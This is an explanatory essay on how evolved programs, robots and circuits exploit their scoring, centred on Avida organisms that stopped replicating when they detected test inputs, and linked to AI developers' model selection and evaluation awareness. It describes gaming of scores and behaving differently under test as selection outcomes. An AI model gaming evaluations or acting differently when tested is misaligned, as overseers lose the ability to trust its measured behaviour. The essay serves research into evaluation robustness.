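# Adaptation to the test in artificial evolution, and what it implies for how AI developers select models

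## How selection by a score works

Artificial evolution is a family of computing methods modeled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as designs for a lens or controllers for a robot. It scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the process for many rounds. Engineers use the method to find designs they could not write down themselves, and biologists use it to run experiments on evolution. Ofria and Wilke estimate in *Avida* that a population of 10,000 self-copying programs can pass through 20,000 generations in a day on a desktop computer, while a similar experiment with bacteria took more than a decade.

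A population adapts to whatever the score rewards, and the score usually stands in for a quality that is harder to measure. As practitioners know well, the scores can therefore rise while the quality stays the same.

### The loop

The idea is about as old as practical computing. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, traces it to several computer scientists who worked separately in the 1950s and 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg used it to tune the shapes of airfoils. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, cared more about adaptation in nature, and his version, the genetic algorithm, became the best known. The variants differ in detail but share one loop:

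1. Make a population of candidates at random. Each candidate is a string of symbols, its genome.
2. Run the fitness function on every candidate. This is the automatic score that decides which candidates leave offspring.
3. Pick parents, giving high scorers a better chance than low scorers.
4. Copy the parents with changes. Mutation alters single symbols at random, and crossover swaps segments between two parents.
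5. Put the offspring in place of the old population and go back to step 2.

Each pass is called a generation, and Mitchell says a typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. She works through one generation with four strings of eight bits, scoring each string by its number of ones. A string's expected number of selections as a parent is its score divided by the average score, which is 3 in this example.

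| Candidate | String | Score | Expected turns as parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

The program now draws four parents, with the odds weighted by score. Suppose it draws B and D as one pair and B and C as the other. A is left out by chance, although it scored higher than C. B and D swap everything after their first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not cross over, so their offspring start as plain copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copy of B, lowering each string's score by one point. The new population scores 3, 5, 1 and 5. Its average has risen from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string of the first generation is gone and both mutations lowered scores. With enough repetitions, the loop produces a string of eight ones.

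Designers can choose the selection pressure, which is how strongly a difference in score changes a candidate's chance of being copied. *Evolutionary Computing*, by Eiben and Schoenauer, describes a common scheme called the tournament, in which the program draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. If it draws two at a time from Mitchell's four strings, with repeats allowed, B wins 44% of the tournaments and C wins 6%. If it draws four at a time, B wins 68% and C wins less than 0.5%.

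Eiben and Schoenauer also note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the algorithm. This does no harm in Mitchell's example, because the designer wants ones and the score counts ones. In real problems, the score seldom matches what the designer wants so exactly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains fitness functions with the example of someone who wants a stable gait for a legged robot and scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. Distance is a sensible stand-in for stability, but the algorithm measures only distance, so any other way of covering the same ground before a fall scores just as well.

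### Programs that copy themselves

Selection by a fitness function resembles a horse breeder deciding which animals to mate. Some researchers set up a different kind of digital evolution, in which nobody chooses which programs reproduce. The programs must copy themselves, and whichever copies fastest fills the machine.

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, an early system of this kind. Ray wrote an ancestral program of 80 instructions that only reproduced, and put it in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The programs competed for processor time and space, and occasional errors caused mutations. When the memory filled up, the system removed the oldest programs. Genomes began to shrink because shorter programs take less time to copy. Parasites then evolved that had lost their copying code and ran a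 neighbour's instead, followed by hosts that the parasites could not use. Ray had not specified any of these outcomes. He argued that a preset criterion limits what can evolve, whereas self-copying organisms are free to "invent their own fitness functions".

Without a score, there can be no gap between the score and what it stands for. A program in Tierra that copies itself by a trick has still copied itself. The gap appears once an experimenter wants programs to do something in particular. Ofria and Wilke recount how Chris Adami, working with Tierra in 1992, gave extra processor time to programs that output the sum of two of their inputs. The programs still copied themselves, but now under a reward he had designed. Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown went on to build Avida, which combines self-copying with rewards of this sort. The clearest known case of evolved programs behaving differently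 under test comes from Avida.

### Four ways to fit the test

Test-specific adaptation is a heritable change that raises the score under the test's conditions without a matching gain in the intended quality elsewhere. Because the change must be heritable, the definition excludes candidates that score well once by luck, whose offspring will not repeat the score. A rising score alone cannot show whether an adaptation is test-specific, so someone has to measure the quality in another way or in another place. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

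Four forms of it turn up in the records of artificial evolution, and they call for different remedies.

A loophole is a way to score well that the designer did not intend but the scoring allows. Lehman and colleagues report a case from automatic program repair in which the fitness function checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. The evolved "repair" always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Such a candidate behaves the same everywhere, so it will pass the same test in any laboratory. Researchers can detect the loophole only by examining what the candidate does or by using a different test.

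A flaw in the simulator can mislead selection even when the score is the right one. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot and scored them by the distance covered in ten seconds, which was what they wanted to improve. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation. On the physical robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so results varied widely between runs. The main cause of the drop was that the simulator modeled slipping feet poorly, so gaits that relied on complicated contact with the ground went farther in simulation than they did under real friction.

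The controller had only two adjustable numbers, so the team could map nearly everything it was able to do, with 5,500 trials on the robot and as many in simulation. Plenty of settings covered more than 900 mm in both. Good gaits that worked on the real robot were there for the taking, then, but the simulated distance could not tell them apart from the bad ones. Mouret and colleagues call the loss of performance on the physical robot the reality gap. (*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a recent review, applies the name to the underlying mismatch between the simulated and the real environment.)

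An evolved design can come to depend on the conditions of its test even when no simulator is involved. Lehman and colleagues retell an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperatures of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Although the score was fair, every measurement had come from the same chip in the same place, and the circuit had adapted to both.

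Test detection means behaving differently under test because something in the conditions reveals that it is a test. The Avida programs did this when they stopped replicating in the environment where the experimenter measured them but replicated quickly outside it. The other three forms leave evidence of the problem. For example, anyone who inspects the output can see an empty list, and a bad gait fails the first time it is used on a real floor. With test detection, the test results show no problem, and repeating the test under the same conditions gives the same results.

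The borders are not sharp, partly because whether an adaptation is test-specific depends on what the designer wanted as well as on what evolved. Lehman and colleagues, who collected their cases from the researchers involved, sort them differently. They put the Avida programs under badly specified fitness functions and Thompson's circuit under unexpected but valid solutions. The second choice is defensible, because the circuit was a valid solution if Thompson only wanted it to work on his bench. It becomes an example of test-specific adaptation once somebody wants it to work on another chip or in a colder room.

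### Why none of this needs intent

The loop involves no intent to cheat, although the researchers often describe these cases as cheating. Mutation is random and undirected, as Eiben and Schoenauer stress, and selection is a calculation on scores.

Suppose that one candidate in a hundred carries a mutation that doubles its score, that everyone else scores the same, and that the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to score. If *p* is the share of carriers now, then, leaving luck and further mutation aside, their share in the next generation is

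2*p* / (2*p* + (1 − *p*)).

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore doubles every round, from 1 : 99 to 2 : 99 to 4 : 99. After seven rounds it is 128 : 99 and the carriers are in the majority. If the mutation raised the score by only 10%, the carriers would need about 48 rounds to draw level. (Luck matters in practice, especially early on, when a single bad draw can remove a new mutation.)

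The formula has no term for how the mutation doubled the score. A better gait, a gait that works only on simulated friction and a habit of holding back during tests all spread at the same rate if they bring the same advantage. Random change produces some of these more easily than others, and Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the solution the experimenter hoped for. Test detection can evolve without any understanding on the program's part, as long as an instruction happens to respond to some feature of the test and selection favours the programs that have it.

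### Surprising and valid

Many evolved solutions look like tricks but aren't. A good example is a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. Beforehand, they used evolution in simulation to build a stock of different gaits. They classed each gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, to the nearest quarter. With five possible values per foot, there were 15,625 types. For each type, the program kept the gait that covered the most distance in five seconds. After 40 million simulated trials, it had found gaits for about 13,000 of the types.

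The team thought one type was impossible, the one in which all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time. The program found a gait of that type too. Lehman and colleagues report that the video showed a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The robot did what the researchers had asked, which was to move fast without using its feet. This also served the purpose behind the task, because a robot with broken legs may need to get about without its feet. The elbow walk is a valid answer to the task even though the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, while the robot was still turning over. The researchers left that moment out to measure the settled gait, in which the robot covers its distance, and not the starting position. A more serious reservation is that the gait is simulated. Cully and colleagues treat every gait in the stock as a low-confidence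 prediction until the physical robot has tried it, so the simulation doesn't establish how well the elbow walk would carry over to hardware.

Another item on Lehman and colleagues' list of valid surprises is harder to accept as valid. An experimenter rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so one wasted step at the end seemed unavoidable. But one organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. This solution is elegant, but it would presumably fail on a trail of any other length. For an experimenter who wanted good trail-followers in general, it would be test-specific adaptation. The elbow walk was more surprising and has the better claim to be valid, so surprise is a poor guide to which solutions to distrust.

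### Why the question arises for AI developers

In iterated model selection, an AI developer trains a model, tests it, keeps or alters it based on the results, and builds the next one on what passed. Like artificial evolution, this process involves variation, a score, and copying of what scored well. Lehman and colleagues draw a related connection between badly specified fitness functions and the reward functions used to train AI, where an objective that looks sensible can produce perverse results. But developers change their models on purpose, compare far fewer candidates than the 40 million for the walking robot, and can look at much more than a single number. Any of these differences might weaken adaptation to the test. Deliberate revision might also strengthen it, since a person trying to raise a particular score will probably get there sooner than random mutation would. How much carries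 over depends on which features of selection produce test-specific adaptation. Researchers have been able to vary those features in artificial evolution and watch the result.

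## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria, one of the builders of Avida, tried to keep a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway, because some organisms had evolved not to replicate during the test. Ofria tried several ways to stop this before one worked.

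### How an Avida organism earns its speed

An Avida organism is a short program that runs on its own simulated computer. In the experiments that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, the ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. As in Tierra, copying errors cause mutations. When an organism divides, Avida puts the offspring into one of a fixed number of cells, usually replacing any organism already there, so organisms that copy themselves faster come to fill more of the cells.

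An organism can replicate faster by copying itself more efficiently or by earning more processor time. Avida gives each organism input numbers of 32 binary digits and speeds up its processor if it outputs the right answer to one of the rewarded logic tasks. The simplest task, NOT, is to flip every digit of an input, and Lenski and colleagues doubled an organism's speed for it. The hardest, EQU, is to mark the positions where two inputs agree, so that 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. They multiplied an organism's speed by 32 for that. An output with even one wrong digit earns nothing, and each task is rewarded only once in an organism's lifetime. But the rewards multiply, so an organism that did all nine tasks would earn a speed-up of 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33 million.

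Ofria and Wilke explain that Avida sets an organism's new speed only when it divides, and gives that speed to both parent and offspring. A task performed during one round of copying therefore speeds up the next round.

Avida checks only the output, not how the organism produced it. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, by 23 different routes, and the organisms that first performed it used a median of 28 instructions to do so. Evolution in Avida can therefore produce behaviour that depends on the input numbers, even in complicated ways.

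### A test for every mutant

Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account. Ofria was studying how organisms evolve under high mutation rates, where a slow replicator can beat a fast one if mutations harm it less. For example, if genome A makes 15 copies in the time genome B makes 10, but mutations ruin half of A's copies and a fifth of B's, A ends up with 7.5 working copies on average and B with 8. Ofria and Wilke call this "survival of the flattest", because small changes to the winners' genomes make little difference to their performance.

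In an Avida experiment, a lineage may do well because it is robust to mutation or because it has evolved the ability to perform another rewarded task. Ofria wanted to separate these effects, so he tried to disable every mutation that raised the replication rate. Avida is designed to allow this kind of intervention. Ofria and Wilke describe another experiment that reverses only the neutral mutations, which they note would be impossible in a natural population.

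He set the system to pause at each mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest. This should have stopped replication rates from improving, and at first it did, but later they began to rise.

It took Ofria some time to find the reason. Organisms in the population received random input numbers, but he had kept the inputs in the test environment the same. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test numbers. The test recorded no replication for these organisms, so they escaped the rule, which deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

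Avida's test environment runs an organism until it produces a viable offspring or a time limit passes. If the time limit passes first, the system assumes the organism is dead. Letting dead mutants through would be harmless because they leave no descendants, but these mutants failed to replicate only in the test. Ofria and Wilke list two differences between the test environment and the live population: the supply of limited resources and the presence of other organisms. The organisms in this case responded to a third difference, the input numbers.

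Neither published account prints the evolved code, but it needed only ordinary instructions. Avida's instruction set includes comparisons between stored numbers, and a mutation that puts one between an input and the copying loop can make replication depend on that input. The comparison would have to be fairly selective to avoid stalling the program often on live inputs. If all 32 binary digits of those inputs were random, a program that stalled whenever the first digit was 1 would stall on half of them, while one that stalled only on one exact number would stall on about one in four billion.

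The delay before the rise makes sense too. A mutation that stalls copying on the test numbers brings no benefit by itself. It passes the test, because the mutant is no faster than its parent, and then it makes little difference in the live population. The benefit comes with the next useful mutation in the same line, which the system would have deleted anywhere else. The two changes need not happen together, so chance has much less to accomplish. (This order of events is a reconstruction. Lehman and colleagues report only that the rates were flat at first and rose later.)

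### Random inputs and part-time performers

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the live ones, which removed the cue. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that earned them speed only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during its test, and the mutants that got through could replicate faster afterwards.

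An organism of this kind behaves the same way on average in the test and outside it, so it was no longer detecting the test. It also needs no source of randomness of its own, because a program that performs the task only when a certain digit of the input is 1 will do so about half the time if the inputs are random. It exploited the fact that the system tested a mutant only once, while the reward lasted for generations.

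An illustration with invented numbers shows how well this can pay. Let *p* be the chance that a mutant performs the task on any one occasion. It passes its single test with probability 1 − *p*. After that, its line grows each generation by a factor of 1 + *bp* relative to organisms that never perform the task, where *b* is the size of the reward. Starting from one mutant, the expected size of its line after *t* generations, relative to a non-performer's, is

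(1 − *p*)(1 + *bp*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the expected relative size is 0.5 × 1.5<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting *b* = 1 means that performing the task doubles growth, much as performing NOT doubled an organism's speed in the work of Lenski and colleagues. The expected relative size starts at 0.5, reaches 0.75 after one generation, passes 1 in the second, at about 1.13, and is about 29 after ten. These figures are averages over mutants that die in the test and mutants that survive it and grow at the full rate.

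A mutant that always performs the task (*p* = 1) never survives the test, and one that never performs the task gains nothing, so the best value of *p* lies in between. It rises with the time available and is about 0.82 over ten generations. Fewer than one in five mutants with that value would survive the test, but the expected relative size would be about 72.

This assumes that the system does not retest copies without new mutations, which fits the description of a test at each mutation. But under a high mutation rate, many offspring carry new mutations. Suppose the system retests a share *m* of the copies in each generation and deletes those that perform the task. With *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the size of the line is then multiplied by 1.5 × (1 − *m*/2) per generation, so the line grows as long as *m* is below two-thirds. If the system retested every copy, the factor would be 0.75 and the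 line would die out.

More frequent random testing would not reliably have solved Ofria's problem. If the reward quadruples growth (*b* = 3), the factor is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 even when every copy faces the test, so the line keeps growing. Lenski and colleagues gave a reward of this size, a fourfold increase in speed, for AND, one of the easier tasks on their list.

### Measuring in the live population

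Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and having the system delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This method did not rely on results from the isolated test.

The first repair had made the test's inputs resemble the live ones, but the test was still a separate occasion, so an organism could gain from what it did afterwards. The lineage rule removed this opportunity by deleting organisms that replicated faster in the population, which was the only way they could benefit from a task. In the illustration, the copies that perform the task now disappear before they can use the extra speed, so the line changes by a factor of 1 − *p* each generation. This factor is highest, at 1, when *p* is zero, so performing the task even part of the time can only reduce the line.

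The rule depends on unusual access to the organisms. Avida records every organism's ancestry and sets its processor speed, so an experimenter can observe the rewarded behaviour wherever it occurs. An experimenter who can measure candidates only before releasing them cannot do this.

### When discriminating pays

Selection in the live population favoured organisms that replicated fast, while the test removed them. In the version with fixed test inputs, an organism could in principle show any of four combinations of behaviour in the live population and the test.

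| In the test | In the live population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates faster than its parent | Replicates faster | Deleted |
| Replicates faster than its parent | Does not | Deleted |
| Does not | Does not | Survives without an advantage |
| Does not | Replicates faster | Survives and spreads |

Only the last combination gets the reward and avoids the penalty, and it requires an organism to behave differently in the two places. This was possible because the program could respond to the fixed inputs.

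Most artificial evolution lacks this conflict. When the fitness function alone determines which organisms reproduce, behaviour outside the test has no effect on selection. Failing outside his laboratory gave Thompson's circuit no selective advantage, whereas organisms in Ofria's experiment gained one by behaving differently in the test and in the population. A designer who penalises a trait in a test while rewarding it everywhere else should therefore expect selection to favour any heritable way of telling the two situations apart, which is a worse problem than a test that generalises poorly.

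The repairs provide rough experimental evidence for that explanation. When Ofria changed the inputs, the organisms' way past the test changed too, and when he measured replication in the live population, the improvement stopped. But neither account reports a comparison run, such as one with the same test and no reward for the tasks, or gives figures for how much each repair slowed the rise. The argument from opposing pressures is convincing mainly because the arithmetic of selection makes any other result unlikely once a suitable mutation appears.

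Ofria described the organisms' behaviour to the science magazine Discover (2005) as a decision: "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" His description invites comparison with evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is probably being tested. But for the organisms to behave this way, their copying only had to depend on certain input numbers.

### What one researcher's account can establish

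Both published accounts trace back to Ofria, and there seems to be no public log or independent record of the runs. Lehman and colleagues link the case to a 2001 paper on high mutation rates by Ofria and four co-authors. Its abstract describes populations that evolved at two different mutation rates and then competed, but it does not mention the deletion of faster mutants. The link therefore shows which project the episode belonged to but does little to confirm that it happened.

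The two accounts differ in some details. Discover dates the experiment to "not long ago", which is a little odd for work that led to a paper in 2001. It also reports that Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting. Discover describes the organisms as no longer processing numbers when they received the test inputs, while Lehman and colleagues write that they stopped replicating. Either behavior would have got a mutant past the rule, since an organism that skips its tasks earns no extra speed. The part-time performers and the lineage rule appear only in Lehman and colleagues' later account.

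These discrepancies look like the ordinary changes that occur when a story is retold. Both accounts include a test at each mutation, the deletion of improved mutants, a later rise in replication, and the test's numbers as the cue to stop replicating. Discover published these elements 13 years before Lehman and colleagues did, so they were not added in the years between.

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions, printed 32 as a "greatest hits" collection and made the contributors co-authors. They describe the result as fact-checked, and first-hand accounts are an improvement on stories that had circulated by word of mouth. But the checking was not independent in this case, because Ofria is one of the co-authors and Dusan Misevic, one of the three lead authors, had worked on Avida at Michigan State University, where Ofria ran the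 laboratory.

One sound case is enough to show that test detection can evolve without understanding. The figure of 32 cases out of 90 doesn't show how often it evolves, because that fraction measures how selective the editors were. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many experiments gave evolution a similar opportunity, including those in which nothing odd happened, and nobody collected that number. The bias could go either way. People volunteer their best stories, which makes strange outcomes look more common than they are. But researchers usually fix such problems and publish only the final, successful experiment, as Lehman and colleagues point out, so many cases must have gone unrecorded.

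Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They have a great deal of experience and may well be right, but they collected their evidence by asking for surprising stories, which would make surprise look common whether or not it is. They propose a survey of practitioners, but that would still count surprises of every sort, including harmless ones such as simulated robots that gallop like horses. Avida is free to download, so someone could study Ofria's case more directly by rerunning the experiment a few hundred times, with and without rewards for the tasks, and counting how often organisms evolve that stop replicating in the test.

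## Evolved programs, bodies and circuits that exploited their scoring

The Avida organisms behaved differently in the test than outside it. Most of the other recorded cases are simpler, because the candidate behaves the same way everywhere and gets a higher score than it deserves. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises its practitioners most often when they select for something other than what they intended. The flaw may lie in the score's formula, the test cases, the order of the test items, the simulator or the room where the experiment is run. Its location affects how people can detect it and whether a fix will last.

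### Falling over instead of walking

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small networks driving their joints. Mutation could change both the body and the network. Sims scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, he instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted, which carried them farther.

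Height raised the score because a taller body moves further when it falls. When a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre of mass ends up half the pole's length to one side. The centre of a 10-metre pole therefore moves 5 metres, an average of half a metre per second over a 10-second test, without the use of a joint. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Each mutation that adds height therefore raises the score immediately, while a leg adds little until a network swings it in a useful rhythm.

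Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall before he measured its speed. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. He kept this step when he later made pairs of creatures compete for a cube. As a further precaution, he started each creature behind a slanting plane, so taller ones had to start farther from the cube.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower scored nothing because its bottom block never left the ground.

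Under the new formula, some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The formula tracked the block that served as the foot. The creature kicked this foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

The second formula would have worked better if it had measured the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment, because the head is near the ground while the foot is up. Sims seems to have scored his own jumpers this way, but they got off the ground through a bug in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way.

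A similar sequence ended a collaboration between William Punch and a group of physicists, who were looking for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' well-tested energy model. The first run put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid that, but the next run produced excellent energies while breaking a different physical law, and the physicists gave up.

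### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. Weimer (2013), one of its designers, listed what went wrong in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. The sorting program that always returned an empty list came from a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs.

GenProg had produced a similar repair on what Weimer calls its first day. It was repairing a small web server that attackers could take over through its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The team had five tests of ordinary functions such as fetching a page. GenProg removed the POST feature, which fixed the vulnerability without breaking any of those functions. When the team added a sixth test, presumably one that used POST legitimately, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

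Removing code can also be a reasonable repair. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, look back on GenProg and describe a fix to the directory server OpenLDAP. GenProg deleted a faulty loop that checked very large request tags. This stopped an attack but limited the tags to a maximum of 127. Since OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, the server behaved in practice just as it did with the developers' own fix. Both deletions passed the tests the team had at the time, so the score did not show that this one was harmless and the POST deletion was not. As Le Goues and colleagues point out, tests are a partial specification, so there is always some program that passes them and fails at the rest of the job. (Researchers have since measured how often evolved repairs do so.)

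In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers inspected the programs and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and with the files missing, the comparison gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

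Selection played a smaller part in this case than in the others. The program that deleted the files gained no advantage, because every program got the same score. A random edit had broken the scoring, and from then on the scores carried no information about any of the programs. The underlying mistake was to let candidate programs write to the files used to grade them.

Other candidates exploited weaknesses in the system that ran the tests. The team limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop runaway programs, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time. In work on the programming language PHP, two layers of test software interpreted a numerical error code differently, so a crash could register as a pass, and Weimer reports that GenProg's repair was a program that always crashed.

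Lehman and colleagues say that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in the cases of the empty list, the deleted files and the sleeping programs. They don't say how many attempts this took.

### Food, poison, food, poison

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. They showed each network a series of objects several times, rewarded it for eating food and punished it for eating poison. In each generation they randomly reassigned which objects were edible, so a network could not inherit the answers and had to learn them during its lifetime.

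The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, so they could hardly have been telling food from poison. The team found that the experiment always alternated the two. The networks were reversing their last response, eating one item and refusing the next.

This shortcut was simpler than learning and could also score better, in which case selection would favour it even over a perfect learner. A network that learns has to eat each poisonous object once to identify it, while a network that alternates makes at most one mistake, at the start.

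Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. If half the items are food, alternation is then no better than guessing. Random inputs had not been enough in the Avida case, because organisms that replicated faster still had an advantage outside the test. Ellefsen's networks were selected only on their test performance, so selection no longer favored alternation once the order was random.

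### Free energy

Physics simulators advance in small time steps, and the errors in each step can add up to a source of energy. Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during a step. For a part that swings back and forth without friction, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + *h*<sup>2</sup>*ω*<sup>2</sup>,

where *h* is the length of the step in seconds and *ω* is the rate of the swing in radians per second. Take a step of a hundredth of a second, a figure chosen for illustration. A slow swing with *ω* = 1, which takes about six seconds, gains roughly 10% in energy over ten seconds. A swing ten times as fast gains a factor of about 21,000.

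Drag would limit such gains in simulated water, but fast movement still has the advantage. Sims's evolved swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator he eventually published used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size. Lehman and colleagues report that after he patched the exploits, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

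Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots for locomotion in a simulator that set its time step automatically. To save computing time, it used large steps for robots with few cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Robots then evolved with only a few cells. During one large step, the bottom of such a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, and the robot vibrated across the floor.

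Mutations to the body thus also changed the accuracy of the test, and selection favoured bodies that made it less accurate. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and changed how the step was calculated. The last change addressed the cause most directly.

Robert Feldt's 1997 case depended on a number too large for the computer to store. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane hooks a cable and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller had to stop the plane without putting much stress on it, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

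Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When a calculated force was too large, the stored number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does when it passes its highest reading. A controller could therefore get a perfect stress score by applying an enormous force. Lehman and colleagues don't explain why the simulator still counted the aircraft as stopped, or how Feldt repaired it, but they say the episode led to early work on using evolution to find software bugs.

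### A circuit fitted to its bench

A circuit evolved on a real chip can exploit physical conditions, such as the chip's temperature and location, rather than flaws in a simulator. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used 100 cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. A genome of 1,800 bits set the cells' functions and connections. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at about 1 and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, even though the cells react in a few billionths of a second and one cycle of a tone lasts tens or hundreds of thousands of times longer.

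Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during every burst, and the score was

(1/10) × | *k*<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |.

Thompson set the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> so that a circuit that merely connects its input to its output would score zero. The integrator measured the two tones slightly differently, so with equal constants these useless circuits got a small positive score and the population could not evolve past them. The constants differ by less than 1%, which shows that a small scoring flaw can stall a population when no available mutation produces a better circuit.

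After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells affected its performance, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of those cells at a constant value still made the circuit worse, perhaps because neighbouring cells influenced each other through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The chip's case had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady and briefly jumped to the wrong voltage.

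He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

These failures are milder than the story's reputation suggests. Thompson expected the circuit to have trouble on another chip of the same type, since no two chips have identical delays, but he did not try one in the 1996 paper. The claim in later retellings that the circuit relied on one chip's quirks is plausible, but it goes beyond what he measured there.

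### A radio in place of an oscillator

Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, at 25 kHz. He gave evolution ten transistors and a board of programmable switches but no capacitors, which normally do the timing. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how he arrived at the score. Networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation gave selection nothing to work with. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

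*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − | *f*<sub>target</sub> − *f* |),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant and *f* is the average frequency. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. At or below 60 Hz, a circuit scored only *a*. Layzell chose this limit so that hum from the British mains supply, at 50 Hz, would not pass for oscillation.

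Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Layzell had guarded against a different stray signal in the room. The score used 20 samples taken a ten-thousandth of a second apart, and over those 2 milliseconds the radio signals were steady enough to score well.

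The board's printed copper tracks could serve as a radio aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance a radio also needs. The output voltage of many of the circuits rose when someone brought a hand close. This evidence makes the explanation likely, although Bird and Layzell do not report switching off the computers to see whether the signal disappeared. They also do not report fixing the test. A longer sampling window would probably have removed most of the advantage, but it would have made the tests slower.

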